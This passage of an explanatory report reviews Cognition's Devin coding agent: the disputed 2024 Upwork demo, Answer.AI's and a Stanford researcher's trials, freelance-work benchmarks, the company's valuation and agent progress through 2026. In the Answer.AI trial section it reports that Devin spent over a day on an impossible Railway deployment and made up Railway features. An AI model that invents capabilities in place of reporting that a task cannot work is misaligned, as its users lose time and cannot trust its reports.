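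The critics largely accepted the defence that every company selects its demos. According to 80 Level, a machine-learning engineer named Devansh noticed the words "road damage" in the search box on Upwork, so whoever made the video had searched for this type of job. Gun.io credits Brown with the same observation. 80 Level treats the choice as normal for promotional material, and Gun.io grants that it isn't damning in itself. But selection makes the result look worse for Devin, because a company that can pick any job and any attempt will presumably show one of its best, and even this one left out what the client had asked for.

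One commenter called faking a demo a necessary evil, arguing that the attention brings in users, who will then find out for themselves whether the product works. In April 2024, most potential users couldn't test Devin because Cognition was still deciding whom to admit.

A journalist with no knowledge of programming could have caught the most damaging problem by reading the client's posting to the end and asking Cognition who had paid for the work. Nine months later, *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* showed that the original impression had lasted even among experienced developers. Brown asked companies to tell the truth about what they sell. He asked journalists, bloggers and influencers to check a claim before repeating it and, if they couldn't judge it themselves, to find somebody who could or leave it alone.

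## How Devin and its maker fared from 2024 to 2026

For nine months after the launch, Cognition chose who could use Devin. In December 2024 it opened the product to any engineering team for $500 a month, and within weeks some customers were publishing their failures and successes with it.

### What paying users found

The most useful account came from Answer.AI, a small AI research lab. Three of its staff gave Devin 20 tasks over a month and described each in an appendix to *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*. They counted 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results.

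Their first task was to copy data from Notion, an app for notes and databases, into a Google spreadsheet. Devin read the documentation, guided its user through the Google menus needed to get access credentials, and delivered a correctly filled sheet. This took about an hour, but only a few minutes of the user's time. Devin also built a tracker of planetary positions for a staff member who gave all his instructions by phone. The third success is more debatable. Devin wrote research notes on building a chat bot, with sample code that didn't entirely work, but the user was happy because he only wanted the general idea.

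In one of the inconclusive tasks, the lab asked Devin to put several applications into a single deployment on Railway, a hosting service that doesn't support this. Devin spent more than a day on it and made up Railway features. A competent engineer would presumably have reported within an hour or two that it couldn't work.

The lab was even more bothered that it could not predict which tasks would succeed, since tasks that resembled the early successes failed in unexpected ways. If 15% of tasks succeed and nobody knows which, a success has to save almost six times as much time as a failure wastes (0.85 / 0.15 ≈ 5.7) for the user to break even. In one failure, a staff member spent several hours trying to get a feature working with Devin, then gave up and wrote it alone in about 90 minutes.

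Devin succeeded at three of the 20 tasks, which is a small sample. The Wilson formula, which suits small samples better than the one used above for SWE-bench, gives a 95% range of roughly 5% to 36% for its success rate. That range assumes that the tasks were drawn at random from a larger pool of work, but the staff simply picked things they wanted done. At least six of the 14 failures involved nbdev or FastHTML, programming tools that the lab relies on and most programmers have never used. Excluding those six tasks raises the success rate to 3 in 14, or 21%, which is still far too low for an engineer working unsupervised.

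Yijia Shao, who researches AI agents at Stanford, wrote a second account after taking out a one-month subscription with a student to prepare some research code for release. Shao's *Hands-on Experience with Devin* (2025) gives no success count but sorts the failures by cause: poor communication with the user, losing track of the current state of the work, bad planning, and missing the limits of the working environment. This diagnosis suited Shao, who had just published a paper arguing that agents should collaborate with their users. Shao noted that the best scores on SWE-bench Lite had risen from 0.33% to 55% in little more than a year, while Answer.AI had got 3 usable results out of 20. But Shao also called Devin "a solid step" and said it was the only agent, apart from Shao's own work, that had proved usable over multiple sessions.

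These trials are the best outside evidence of how well Devin worked around the end of 2024. The version Cognition had shown in March was probably no better, since the company had released updates in the months between.

### Freelance work as a test

Two benchmarks published in 2025 come closer than either trial to showing whether an agent could earn a living on Upwork, because researchers built them from jobs that people had paid freelancers to do. Neither study tested Devin.

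OpenAI's *SWE-Lancer*, by Miserendino, Wang and colleagues (2025), uses 1,488 tasks that the expense-software company Expensify had posted on Upwork, worth $1 million in total. In about half, the model writes the code. In the rest, it acts as a manager and picks the best of several proposals from freelancers. For the coding tasks, professional engineers wrote tests that click through the app in a browser as a user would. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at first, solving 26.2% of the coding tasks in the public part of the benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI reported 81.4% for its model GPT-5.3-Codex on a trimmed set of those tasks.

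The rise is remarkable, but all the tasks concern one company's software, and the researchers had set up the working environment beforehand. In the Upwork demo, the client mostly needed help setting up the environment.

The other benchmark covers a much wider range of work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. They bought samples of past work from freelancers and added some projects from elsewhere. The median project had taken a human 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the original brief and input files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. The researchers kept 230 projects private so that models couldn't train on them.

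Manus, the best of the agents in the first round, completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard. Its acceptable work was worth $1,720 at the freelancers' prices, out of a possible $143,991. Many failures were basic. Nearly 18% of the deliverables had corrupted files and about 36% were incomplete, including a video that ran 8 seconds when the client asked for 8 minutes. Eighteen months after Cognition told viewers that Devin could make money on Upwork's "messy tasks", leading agents from several companies could do very little of the freelance work in this sample.

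The scores have risen since. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models do substantially more of the work than their predecessors. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The evaluators had judged only 218 of Fable 5's 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model, but its score would still be 14.6% if it had failed the other 22. Anthropic has released newer models since July, so 16.1% probably understates what agents could do by the end of the year.

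The index is a poor guide to programming in particular. Its makers left out jobs that require talking to the client, as well as back-end development, which evaluators can't easily judge in a web browser. They also made sure that each brief contained enough information to finish the work, which real clients' briefs often lack. Brand and Burnham (2026), writing for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, similarly argue that tasks in such benchmarks are so well defined and self-contained that even a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

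Even so, both benchmarks are far better evidence than Cognition's demo. The agents get the whole request, whereas Cognition gave Devin one sentence of the posting. Every attempt counts towards the score, including failures, and someone other than the agent's maker usually decides what would pass. But no client hired or paid an agent in either study. The "earnings" are what a human received for the same job, so neither study shows an agent making money on Upwork.

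### The company's growth

Brown's video did no visible harm to Cognition's standing with investors. They valued the company at $2 billion in April 2024, the month the video appeared, even though Devin was not yet on general sale.

| Date | Valuation | Run-rate revenue, according to Cognition |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $2 billion | |
| September 2025 | $10.2 billion | |
| May 2026 | $26 billion | $492 million |
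| September 2026 | $48 billion | almost $900 million |
| December 2026 | $78 billion | over $1.4 billion |

Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so for a company growing this fast it is well above actual revenue over the past twelve months. The two most recent figures come from Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026) and Cognition's (2026) post announcing its December round. Both cover the whole company, including Windsurf, a code editor it bought in 2025.

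Cognition's valuation stayed near 53 times revenue between May and September (Dina, 2026, *Cognition hit $48bn without paying a higher multiple*). By December it was about 56 times, so most of the rise in 2026 reflects reported growth in sales, though investors were still paying a very high price for each dollar of sales. When reports of the latest round came out in November, Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of the AI business, asked why the company needed $5 billion (Dina, 2026, *Cognition funding talks value the Devin maker at $75bn*). It eventually raised a little over $3 billion.

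Answer.AI's staff preferred the AI code editor Cursor to Devin because Cursor let them steer the work step by step. But Cognition's new valuation is above the $60 billion at which SpaceX acquired Cursor in 2026, according to a Chinese report, 智东西's *再融200亿！全球最贵AI编程独角兽诞生，三华人创业，超越Cursor* (2026).

All this is decent evidence that large companies find Devin worth paying for, but weaker evidence of how often Devin gets things right. The public has mostly Cognition's own numbers for that. In *Devin's 2025 Performance Review*, a November 2025 post, the company wrote that customers were merging 67% of Devin's pull requests, up from 34% a year earlier. It described Devin as senior-level at understanding a codebase but junior at carrying out the work, and best at clearly specified tasks that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. It also admitted that Devin coped badly with requirements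 that were vague or changed midway.

That is a much more candid description than anything in the launch materials. The doubling is hard to interpret, because customers also learn what to ask for, and a merged change may have needed a lot of human repair first. The figure also leaves out runs that never produced a pull request. Still, by Cognition's own count, customers in 2024 turned down about two out of three of the changes Devin submitted, which makes Answer.AI's experience look less like bad luck.

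The December 2026 announcement is closer to ordinary advertising. Cognition said that the number of Devin's pull requests merged each day had grown 95% since September, which might only mean that it had more customers. It quoted an engineer at the recruiting company Mercor who called his productivity gain of 10 to 15 times "a lower bound". More usefully, it said that Citi had given Devin to 14,000 engineers and was saving 30% on technology vendors, and it linked to the bank's earnings call. In 2024, Cognition hadn't named the companies whose job interviews it said Devin had passed.

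### From autonomous engineer to teammate

Cognition has also changed how it talks about human programmers. The launch post called Devin "fully autonomous", but by the time Shao subscribed, the website advertised a "collaborative AI teammate". A company profile carried by the conference organiser Web Directions combines the two messages, calling Devin "the first autonomous software engineer" and promising to expand human capacity "not by replacing meaningful work but by working alongside people". Stripe's customer page *Cognition CEO Scott Wu on the evolution of AI coding agents* describes the future of software engineering as "not a zero-sum game" between humans and agents.

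This wasn't a complete reversal, since Wu's 2024 post had also described Devin as a teammate that would free engineers for more interesting problems. But the Upwork claim is harder to reconcile with the newer language, because a client who gives a job to Devin doesn't give it to a freelancer. Some sympathetic observers also thought the company aimed to replace engineers. Contrary Research described Cognition's vision as "a scalable alternative to human engineering labor".

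In its newest wording, from December 2026, Cognition wrote that agents are "now capable enough" to work as a team of coworkers, and no longer just as an assistant that people hand individual tasks to. This looks like an accidental concession. If that became true only recently, then the Devin of 2024 was an assistant, and "software engineer" described what the company hoped to build.

### Coding agents in late 2026

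Agents have improved a great deal since the launch. METR measures this by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

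Companies now sell agents for longer assignments. Cognition launched Devin Bots in November 2026, and they can oversee a software project for days or weeks, according to *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent* (Wen Shao, Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have rival products.

A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half its attempts at tasks of that length, and the result applies best to work that a program can check, so a company can't hand over just any three-day job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found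 none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that such charts badly overstate what agents do in practice. He compared time horizons estimated from models' benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own internal use. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those seen inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Those ratios depend on an extrapolation as well as on METR's measurements, and people inside an AI company may well give their agents unusually messy work. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain by method alone.

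Epoch AI's test of models on its own staff's work points to something in between. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models jobs that the organisation does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to people. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the available marks. In an earlier, smaller test, a colleague had tried to hand his own job to AI, and it failed every task.

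The road-damage job from the Upwork demo looks easy by these standards. The client wanted instructions for setting up public code, and anyone can check instructions by following them. A good agent in late 2026 would very probably complete the job if given the client's full posting.

### The 2024 description in hindsight

That doesn't help the 2024 description, which was about a particular recording. No later version of Devin can change what happened in it.

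Later events lend some support to swyx's comparison of the video with a game trailer. The demo has proved a fairly good forecast, better than many programmers expected in 2024. But Cognition didn't present it as a forecast, and a client deciding in March 2024 whether to give Devin work needed to know what it could do that month.

Some critics made the opposite mistake of judging AI agents in general by one false description and one mediocre run. A company may exaggerate because its product is hopeless, or because the product is promising and it wants attention before its rivals get it, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

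Better evidence about where agents were heading already existed in spring 2024. SWE-agent had shown how much a simple loop could add to an existing model, and anyone who had built such a loop could switch to a stronger model as soon as one appeared. Cognition did this repeatedly. Anthropic's *Building an autonomous AI engineer* advertises a 3.5-fold increase in merged pull requests per week after Cognition adopted Claude Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic sells that model, and the figure may include some growth in Devin's use. By late 2026, Cognition was also building its own models on top of Kimi K3, a later model from the Chinese lab Moonshot.
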